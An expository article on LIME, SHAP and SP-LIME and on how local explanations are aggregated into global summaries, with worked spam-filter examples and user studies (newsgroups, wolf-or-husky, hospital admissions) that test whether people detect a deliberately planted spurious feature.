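# Aggregating local model explanations into global patterns, and testing whether users can detect a deliberately biased model

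## From one explained prediction to a picture of the whole model

A local explanation describes how much each input raised or lowered a machine-learning model's output for one prediction. Aggregation combines many local explanations into a summary of the whole model. Researchers hope that people who read the summary will notice if the model relies on a bad rule. They test this by building a model with a flaw they chose and checking whether people find it.

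Most of the models in question are classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category, such as spam or not spam. A classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine features of the input, such as the words of a message, an applicant's income, or the patches of a photograph. People call a neural network or a collection of a thousand decision trees a black box because they can feed it inputs and see its outputs, but the way it combines features is too complicated for them to follow.

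Developers usually judge such a model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it correctly labels data set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the real world. The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they contain the same misleading correlation.

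*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on webpages about the same two subjects, where guessing would get 50%.

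Medical images have the same problem. A team led by the American hospital system Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoid beer or refried beans, although a knee cannot reveal either. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out parts of chest X-rays. For all five conditions studied, classifiers trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Some of that may be legitimate, since the heart lies outside the lungs and fluid can collect around them, but pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself.

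### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the discussion posts. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input.

The procedure first splits the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes altered copies by switching off random subsets of these parts, deleting the words or greying out the patches. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output. Then it fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and allowing only a few non-zero coefficients so that a person can understand the result. Each coefficient is an attribution, the number an explanation gives to one feature. Its sign shows the direction of the feature's effect on the output, and its size shows the strength.

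In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ the black box, $g$ a candidate linear model and $z$ an altered copy of $x$. The string of ones and zeros $z'$ records which parts of $x$ remain in $z$. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the user sets. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short. In the original version, it is infinite for any $g$ with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients.

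In an invented example, a spam filter classifies a message with two informative words, "free" and "meeting". $\sigma$ is set so that each word deleted from a copy of the message halves that copy's weight.

| Words kept | Spam score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| free, meeting | 0.60 | 1 |
| free | 0.90 | 1/2 |
| meeting | 0.10 | 1/2 |
| neither | 0.10 | 1/4 |

The best weighted fit is $g = 0.23 + 0.60\,z'_{\text{free}} - 0.20\,z'_{\text{meeting}}$, so "free" counts towards spam and "meeting" counts against it about a third as strongly. For the original message, the linear model predicts 0.63 and the black box gives 0.60. A linear model cannot reproduce this filter exactly, because "meeting" only matters when "free" is also present.

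That gap is a small example of what Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) call the fidelity issue. Their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, also lists instability. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can yield different attributions. The width is another weakness, since it determines what counts as "local" and the method doesn't specify its value.

### SHAP

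Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from game theory instead. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides one prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine the players joining one at a time, each taking credit for whatever changes on arrival. A player's Shapley value is that credit averaged over every possible order of arrival. With features as players,

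$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of features added before feature $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In the spam filter, adding "free" to an empty message raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90, a change of 0.80. Adding it to a message that contains only "meeting" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, a change of 0.50. The attribution for "free" is the average of these changes, 0.65. For "meeting", the two changes are 0 and −0.30, so its attribution is −0.15. Adding both attributions to the empty message's score of 0.10 gives 0.60, the score for the message with both words.

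Deleting a word from a text makes that feature unknown, but a feature such as an applicant's age can't be deleted. For such features, SHAP averages the model's output over the values the unknown features might take. When every feature is unknown, this gives the base value, which is the model's average prediction. The attributions add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction being explained. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

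Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the actual prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property, but the two methods are closely related. LIME's regression returns the Shapley values for the spam filter, 0.65 and −0.15, if it gives infinite weight to the full message and the empty one, and equal weight to the two copies in between.

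Those properties do not guarantee that an attribution is local in the everyday sense. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) considered a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative sixth feature, features 3 and 4 play no part in the prediction. SHAP can still give them non-zero attributions, in proportion to how often the other branch applies, even with independent features and exact computation. This happens because SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction, and the average includes the other branch. A reader who takes these attributions to mean that the model used features 3 and 4 for this input will be wrong. LIME also has trouble with this model.

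### The explanation matrix and what people do with it

Explaining many instances gives an explanation matrix, a table of attributions with one row per explained instance and one column per feature. Filling it can be slow. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. At that rate, a thousand rows would take about a week. Tree models are much faster to explain. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports SHAP explanations in 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

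Here is a small invented matrix for the spam filter, now with a third word.

| Message | free | meeting | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| D | 0 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

One way to aggregate the explanations is to show only selected rows. SP-LIME, the selection rule Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, searches for a few explanations that together cover the important features. Here, messages A and C cover all three words. The viewer sees complete explanations next to the messages, which preserves the context, but can't tell how common each pattern is. Someone shown only A and C would conclude that "invoice" always points to spam.

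Summarising columns turns each feature into one number. The plain average for "invoice" is zero because +0.40 and −0.40 cancel, which is why the usual SHAP bar chart averages absolute values. That gives "free" 0.275, "invoice" 0.20 and "meeting" 0.15. Counting non-zero entries instead puts "meeting" first, with three. A column summary covers every row and needs only one line per feature, but it loses the context of each attribution, and averaging absolute values also loses the direction. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) raises the choice of rule as an open question for text models, and in this matrix the choice changes which word ranks first.

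The global ranking also depends on which method produced the local explanations. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, compared global rankings from SHAP and LIME. Their top-ten lists shared eight features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few features. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature, home ownership, eleventh.

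Plotting the distribution of attributions in each column preserves more information. A histogram of the "invoice" column has one bar at +0.40 and another at −0.40, so the reversal is visible. A display that shows aggregated explanations for many instances in this way is an overview interface. But because each column has its own plot, the viewer cannot tell which attributions occurred together in one message, and hundreds of features require hundreds of plots.

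The remaining option is to group rows with similar explanations. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* did this for 2,000 people in a census dataset and found subgroups for whom the model predicted high earnings for similar reasons. Grouping preserves combinations of features and shows how common each combination is, but it obscures differences within a group, and a rare flaw can go unnoticed in a large group. The groups also depend on the analyst's choices. For example, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) converts attributions to absolute shares before clustering, which makes C and D look alike because both are driven mostly by "invoice". With the signs kept, C is closer to A than to D.

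Some methods combine these kinds of aggregation. Amoukou and Brunel measure how much worse each prediction gets without a given feature, cluster the instances by those losses, and average within each cluster, so each instance is assigned the summary for its region.

### Why researchers plant a bias

None of this shows that an aggregated explanation helps anyone find a bad rule. That is hard to test with ordinary data because nobody has a full list of the spurious features a model has picked up, so nobody can tell whether an explanation missed one. Researchers solve this by planting a bias in the model or its training data, so they know which flaw the explanation should reveal.

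Researchers who plant a bias still have to make sure that the model uses it. A network trained on X-rays with a timestamp on every cancer image might rely on the tumour and ignore the timestamp. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled this out by making the original image content a less reliable guide to the label. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add an artificial mark according to the new labels. Without the mark, no model can expect to beat an accuracy of $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the original content doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% on a large test set must come from the mark. They trained 100 bird classifiers this way, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, consistently put nearly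 all of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image on average. So when a participant misses a planted bias, it may be because the explanation failed to show it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check the finished model instead. They add the planted signal to images that the model had put in other classes and count how many switch to the class the signal goes with. They call the model spurious if more than 85% switch, and normal if fewer than 10% switch for every signal and class.

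Testing participants on a normal model matters as much as testing them on a biased one, because someone who distrusts every model will reject all the biased ones, and only their rejection of a normal model reveals that distrust. Explanations can also raise false alarms. In the same experiments, attribution maps highlighted a planted hospital tag even for models that had passed as normal.

A test with people also needs a control group who see the same model without the explanation under test, because some flaws are obvious from the predictions alone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, point out that a study comparing only different explanations will always produce a winner, even if none of them is better than no explanation. They also recommend registering the measures and hypotheses before collecting data.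 For planted biases, that means deciding what counts as an answer. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) asked participants for the planted feature and the label it went with, which are much harder to get right by luck than an answer like "something seems off".

Participants detect bias when they name the flaw. A trust measure, such as a rating of whether to deploy the model, doesn't show whether they have done so, because a participant may reject a model for a reason unrelated to the flaw, or name the flaw and decide it is tolerable. Rong and colleagues also note that people's reported trust often correlates weakly with their behavior.

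In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recorded participants' ratings and reasons separately. The 54 participants rated a dog-breed classifier's fitness for sale from 1 to 5. When the model relied on image backgrounds, most participants said the explanation had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some still recommended selling it. With two of the three explanation methods, the median rating was 2 for this flawed model and 4 for a sound one. With the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

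## Choosing representative explanations: SP-LIME and the wolf-or-husky test

Few people will read hundreds of explanations, so anyone judging a model by its individual predictions has to choose which explanations to read. SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), the selection rule from Ribeiro and colleagues, selects them within a budget $B$, the number of explanations the user is willing to read.

### How the pick works

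SP-LIME first runs LIME on every instance and fills the explanation matrix with absolute values, so $W_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the explanation of instance $i$, without its direction. Each feature then gets an importance score:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|}$$

A feature scores highly if it appears in many explanations or very strongly in a few. Because of the square root, a word that appears in 100 explanations gets ten times the score of an equally strong word that appears in one. Researchers later disputed whether this score captures a feature's importance to the whole model.

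The coverage of a set $V$ of chosen instances is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big]\; I_j$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each feature counts only once, so an explanation adds nothing if its features have already been counted.

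The goal of SP-LIME is to choose the $B$ instances that together have the highest coverage. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Checking every set is impractical, since there are more than a quadrillion ways to choose 6 instances from 1,000. SP-LIME therefore uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with the instance that has the highest coverage, then keeps adding whichever instance raises the total most, until it has chosen $B$ instances.

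The greedy algorithm can miss the best set, but not by very much, because coverage is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an instance never lowers coverage. Submodular means that an instance adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it. *Beyond Active Learning* (2023) gives the formal condition, for any sets $S \subseteq T$ and any $x$ outside $T$:

$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

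Suppose the best set of $B$ instances has coverage $c^*$. At any step, adding all of those instances to the current set would close the gap between its coverage and $c^*$. Submodularity implies that their separate gains add up to at least that much, so at least one of them would close at least $1/B$ of the gap, and the greedy algorithm picks an instance that gains at least as much. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B c^*$, which is less than $c^*/e$. The greedy algorithm therefore reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

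Here is an invented example for a spam filter, with a budget of two. A 1 means the word appears in the explanation of that message.

| Message | free | prize | invoice | meeting | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 |
| **Importance** | 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | |

"Prize" appears in three explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The algorithm takes message 2 first. Message 3 would then add nothing, because message 2 already shows "prize". Messages 1 and 4 would each add one new word with importance 1. If the algorithm breaks the tie by taking message 1, it ends with a coverage of 4.15, and the user never sees "meeting". Messages 1 and 4 together would cover all four words, for a total of 5.15. The greedy choice reaches 81% of that, and the argument above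 guarantees at least 75% for a budget of two.

Explanations with high coverage can still give a poor picture of the model. A word counts as covered whatever the direction or strength of its attribution in the chosen message, so an attribution of 0.01 covers it as fully as one of 0.60. Unlike SP-LIME, the clustering method in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* also reports how many instances each explanation represents. The paper includes a survey of 55 credit modellers, who split almost evenly between the clusters, SP-LIME and no preference when asked which output would more intuitively help them improve a model.

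*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) calls SP-LIME only "kind of global", since it shows a small sample of the model's behaviour. Raising the budget helps, but the survey warns that a longer list of explanations may be harder to understand. The budget also doesn't limit how many explanations SP-LIME has to compute. It has to explain every instance before it can choose a handful, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes in its survey of methods for language models.

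Random selection takes much less computation than SP-LIME, so it is a natural baseline. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) chose four instances by each method and measured how far each was from its nearest neighbour among the four. For the explanations, this distance averaged 0.63 with submodular pick and 0.60 with random selection. For the input features, it averaged 3.20 with submodular pick and 3.75 with random selection. SP-LIME doesn't try to maximise these distances, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the results suggest that a few random picks can already be fairly varied.

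### Simulated users and planted noise

Ribeiro and colleagues first used simulated users to compare submodular and random picks. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They added ten artificial features to each collection. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it no longer helped to predict the label.

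They then trained pairs of random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees (here 30), until they found a pair within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5% apart in test accuracy. Each validation set held 320 reviews, so one more correct answer would have raised accuracy by about 0.3%. The two forests therefore had to get the same number right, and their validation accuracy didn't show which was better.

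The simulated user read $B$ explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. For each validation review, the program removed the marked features from LIME's linear model and checked whether the prediction changed. The user then chose the forest with fewer changed predictions. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with SP-LIME than with LIME and random picks, especially after seeing only a few explanations. With both ways of picking instances, LIME also beat a greedy explainer, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

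The simulated user always recognises an artificial feature and never mistakes a real word for one, so the experiment measures how quickly the explanations show the artificial features. A person looking at the same explanations might not notice those features.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

The next experiment used real people and the discussion posts about Christianity and atheism. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post introducing the method, reports that the header word "Posting" also distinguishes the two groups in the held-out posts, where it appeared in almost 20% of posts but only twice in the Christianity group.

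Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on the same posts after removing many of the misleading features. They tested both on held-out posts and on 819 new webpages about each subject.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New webpages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the positions of the classifiers. They tested LIME and greedy explanations, each with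 submodular and random picks, using 100 people for each of the four combinations.

Most people chose correctly in every setting, and submodular pick improved the results with both kinds of explanation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that, with LIME explanations, 89% chose correctly with submodular pick and 75% with random picks. If those figures are right, a gap that large between two groups of 100 would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

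This is good evidence for the selection rule, since the only thing that changed was which documents people saw. It is weaker evidence for the explanations, because there was no control condition in which people saw the documents alone. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data and still didn't notice the data's serious problems. That makes it less likely that the documents alone would have been enough, but the earlier study used a different task.

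The choice also measures trust, so people could pick correctly without working out what was wrong with the original classifier. Because one classifier was always much worse, the test couldn't show whether people would wrongly distrust a sound model.

A follow-up experiment came closer to testing bias detection. New workers saw ten explanations of the worse classifier, each with ten words, and marked words that it should not use. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. The researchers showed each of these to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round run the same way produced 250. Accuracy on the webpages improved more with SP-LIME than with random picks, though it rose with both. Over the three rounds, people deleted an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with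 random picks. At least half of the users agreed on 174 of the 200.

Marking "Posting" for deletion is close to identifying a spurious feature, although a worker might mark any word that seems unrelated to religion. The workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round and improved the classifier without having seen the webpages used to test it.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The wolf-or-husky test, the best-known experiment in the same paper, doesn't use SP-LIME. The pick rule requires each column to represent the same feature in every row. The word "free" is the same feature in every message, but a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left the problem for later work. People in the test therefore looked at explanations of individual photographs.

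The researchers built a bad classifier on purpose. They selected 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used a pretrained image network to extract features from the photographs, then trained a simple linear classifier on those features. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

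The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Readers judged by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

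| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The paper reports only these totals, so we can't tell how many students changed their minds in each direction. This hardly matters for the snow result. At worst, 15 students began to mention snow and 2 stopped. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 400 times. The fall in trust is less certain. The same calculation gives 1.6% if seven students lost trust and none gained it, but 9% if ten lost it and three gained it.

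The cause of the change is harder to identify, because there was no control condition. Every student answered questions about the same photographs, first without explanations and then with them. By the second round they had had more time to think, and they had already seen the two mistakes, which are strong clues because the background fits the prediction in both and the animal doesn't. Twelve students mentioned snow from the predictions alone, and some of the other 15 might have done so on a second look. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many.

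The scoring was also lenient, since a student only had to mention snow as something the classifier might be using. Before seeing the explanations, every student who mentioned snow had other guesses as well. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the students were much more certain afterwards, but the counts don't measure certainty. The students also didn't see a sound classifier, so nobody knows whether LIME explanations would have lowered their trust in that too.

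The totals show that students' trust in the classifier did not always match whether they detected its reliance on snow. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without mentioning snow. Afterwards, three students trusted it and only two failed to mention snow, so at least one mentioned snow but still trusted the classifier.

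The test provides little evidence about aggregation because this classifier followed the same rule on almost every photograph. Nearly any explanation could reveal that rule, and ten were plenty. The choice of instances matters more when a flaw affects only a few of them. SP-LIME may struggle in that situation, because a feature that appears in few explanations tends to get a low importance score, and the algorithm can use up its budget of explanations on more common features.

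### Repeating the task with a control condition

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) returned to the wolf-or-husky task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, using a larger sample, the same kind of image network and a similar set of photographs. Their results come from 242 crowd workers who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person took part in only one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each.

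Six groups saw explanations, each from a different attribution method, none of which was LIME. A baseline group saw no explanations. The last group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each photograph, which a program produced without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues included these uninformative maps in case highlighting of any kind made people pay more attention.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones shown without explanations. The researchers chose photographs that the classifier got right half the time, so someone who just identified the animal would score about 50%. For each session, they divided a group's accuracy by the baseline group's. The utility score combines the three ratios, and a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

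| What people saw | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| Saliency | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
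| Gradient × Input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |

Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, helped most. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes, came second. Only these two and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image, beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Colin and colleagues took the low score for the uninformative maps as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the group shown those maps scored only about three percentage points below the baseline on average, a small difference for groups of this size.

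These results answer the main objection to the original test. People who saw no explanations also had three sessions to work out the rule, but they did worse than people who saw Grad-CAM maps, so extra time and a second look can't explain the difference. The results for uninformative maps also make it unlikely that highlighting alone was responsible.

But the experiment didn't measure bias detection. A person can learn to predict which photographs the classifier will label "wolf" without being able to say that snow is the reason, or can name snow and still make mistakes on photographs with a pale background. Colin and colleagues chose not to ask about trust, so their results can't confirm the fall from 10 to 3. They compared other methods on Ribeiro's task but left out LIME, so they didn't test the explanations that Ribeiro's students had seen.

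Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other tasks, with about 240 people each. In one, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that people couldn't easily tell apart by shape. Explanations helped there too, but the ranking of the methods changed. Saliency, a map of the model's raw sensitivity to each pixel, had barely helped with wolves but tied for the best score with leaves. They suggest that its grainy maps suit fine details such as leaf veins better than a broad area of background.

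In the other task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers saw images with their correct labels and tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given each image. Visual explanations lowered the workers' average accuracy by roughly 10%.

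Colin and colleagues think the fox explanations failed because an attribution map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier depends on their shape, size or colour. Snow is much easier to spot on a map because it fills a large area clearly separate from the animal.

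## Histograms of many explanations: the house-price study

SP-LIME shows users only a handful of explanations. In 2017, researchers at New York University published two overview interfaces that instead explain every instance they can and display the explanations in groups. A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether grouped explanations helped people spot a bias in a model of house prices.

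### Removing features until the label changes

Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations*, presented an interface called Rivelo. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, presented a larger system for finding faults in a classifier. Both work on data in which each instance is a small set of features, such as the words in a review or the drugs given to a patient. Both explain a prediction by looking for the smallest set of features whose removal changes the predicted label:

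$$\min_{e \subseteq v} |e| \quad \text{such that} \quad L(v \setminus e) \neq L(v)$$

Here $v$ is the instance's set of features and $e$ is the set to remove. The label $L(v)$ is positive if the model's score $P(v)$ is above a threshold $t$, and negative otherwise. The threshold minimizes the number of mistakes on the training data.

Trying every set would take too long, so the researchers adapted a greedy algorithm that David Martens and Foster Provost designed for documents. Like the greedy explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with LIME, the algorithm repeatedly removes the feature that moves the score furthest towards the threshold until the label changes.

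Suppose a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 gives a score of 0.90 to a message containing "free", "prize" and "meeting". Removing "free" lowers the score to 0.60, removing "prize" lowers it to 0.70, and removing "meeting" raises it to 0.95. The algorithm removes "free" because that lowers the score most. Removing "prize" as well lowers the score to 0.20, and the filter no longer calls the message spam, so the explanation is the pair "free" and "prize".

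LIME would give each word an attribution, including a negative one for "meeting". The removal method leaves out "meeting", because deleting it only makes the filter more confident, and doesn't show whether "free" or "prize" matters more. But anyone can check its explanation by deleting the two words and running the filter again. LIME's attributions describe only a linear approximation of the filter, which is why Krause and colleagues chose the removal method. Its explanations are also easy to group by matching sets of words, whereas two rows of LIME attributions almost never match exactly.

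When removing any single feature leaves the score unchanged, the original algorithm stops. The New York researchers' version removes a feature at random and continues, then puts back any features that turned out not to matter. This takes so much computing that explaining even a small dataset can take hours.

If removing features never changes the predicted label, the 2017 workflow lists all of the instance's features as its explanation. This keeps every instance in the display, but the explanation can include features that didn't affect the prediction. For example, suppose a hospital model predicts "sent home" both for a patient on no drugs and for one whose only drug is ibuprofen. Removing the ibuprofen doesn't change the prediction, but the workflow still lists "ibuprofen" as the explanation.

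### Browsing the groups

Tamagnini and colleagues tried Rivelo on a random forest that classified 4,356 Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative, with an AUC of 0.875. Rivelo lists words by how many explanations contain them and shows how many mistakes are associated with each word. When the user selects a word, Rivelo shows every explanation that includes it, with one coloured cell per review and a cross on each wrong prediction. The user can then open the reviews.

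One of the common words was "Dr.", which the model associated with positive reviews. Reading the reviews showed that people tended to name the doctor when they were pleased and to write "the doctor" when they were complaining. The model made mistakes on reviews that broke this pattern, such as one that praised "Dr." but called the staff rude. It also made mistakes on sarcastic uses of "great" and on the phrase "not great".

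Rivelo kept only explanations of up to five words, which covered 76.52% of the test reviews. Users could easily miss a flaw that mainly affected the other quarter. Tamagnini and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't yet tested the interface with users.

The larger system's first screen shows the model's overall accuracy and the spread of its scores. The main screen groups all instances with identical explanations into one row. A bar divides each row into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so the user can see how often the model relies on a set of features and how often it is wrong when it does. A third screen shows the individual instances in a row.

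Each row also has an odds ratio, which compares how common the positive label is in that group and in the rest of the data. If the group contains $P_e$ positive and $N_e$ negative instances, and the rest of the data contains $P_t$ and $N_t$, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P_e/N_e}{P_t/N_t}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \exp\!\left(\log \mathrm{OR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{P_e}+\tfrac{1}{N_e}+\tfrac{1}{P_t}+\tfrac{1}{N_t}}\right).$$

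If the interval includes 1, the group may be no different from everyone else. Sorting rows by how close the ratio is to 1 puts at the top the features that the model uses but gets little information from.

### The hospital model

Krause and colleagues developed this system over a year with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at NYU Langone Medical Center. When the emergency department admits a patient, preparing a bed takes about two hours, and the patient occupies a place in the emergency room in the meantime. The hospital could start preparing the bed sooner if a model predicted admissions from the first drugs that doctors order.

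The team had data on 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted, and 398 different drugs. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.80 on the test patients. Logistic regression and a random forest both reached 0.79, so the scores gave little reason to prefer any of the three. These are some of the larger groups in the explanations of the neural network, with odds ratios worked out from the formula above:

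| Explanation | Patients | Admitted | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin (an antibiotic) | 185 | 136 | 8.7 | 6.2 to 12.2 |
| Sodium chloride (a drip) | 313 | 99 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Diatrizoate meglumine (a dye for scans) | 103 | 31 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Ibuprofen | 231 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.23 |

Vancomycin treats infections and ibuprofen is a common painkiller, so their results made medical sense. Sodium chloride was the most common explanation but gave almost no information about admission, because doctors give it by drip to support many treatments. Doctors order the dye before they know what the scan will show, so ordering it can't reveal the result.

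The team decided that the model needed data on the patients' diagnoses. They collected a new dataset of 154,580 patients and first trained a model on drugs alone to compare it with the old one. Its AUC was only 0.68 because, as the display showed, 62,776 of the test patients (about half) had no recorded drugs, and 11,394 of those had been admitted. The first dataset had excluded such patients, and removing them from the new one brought the AUC back to 0.80.

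Adding diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88 even with those patients included. But almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, and the drugs had nearly disappeared. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model had become little more than a table of admission rates for each diagnosis. The largest group, "Unspecified", had 2,619 patients, about 80% of whom were admitted. The hospital had once let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so a missing diagnosis partly recorded the decision the model was supposed to predict.

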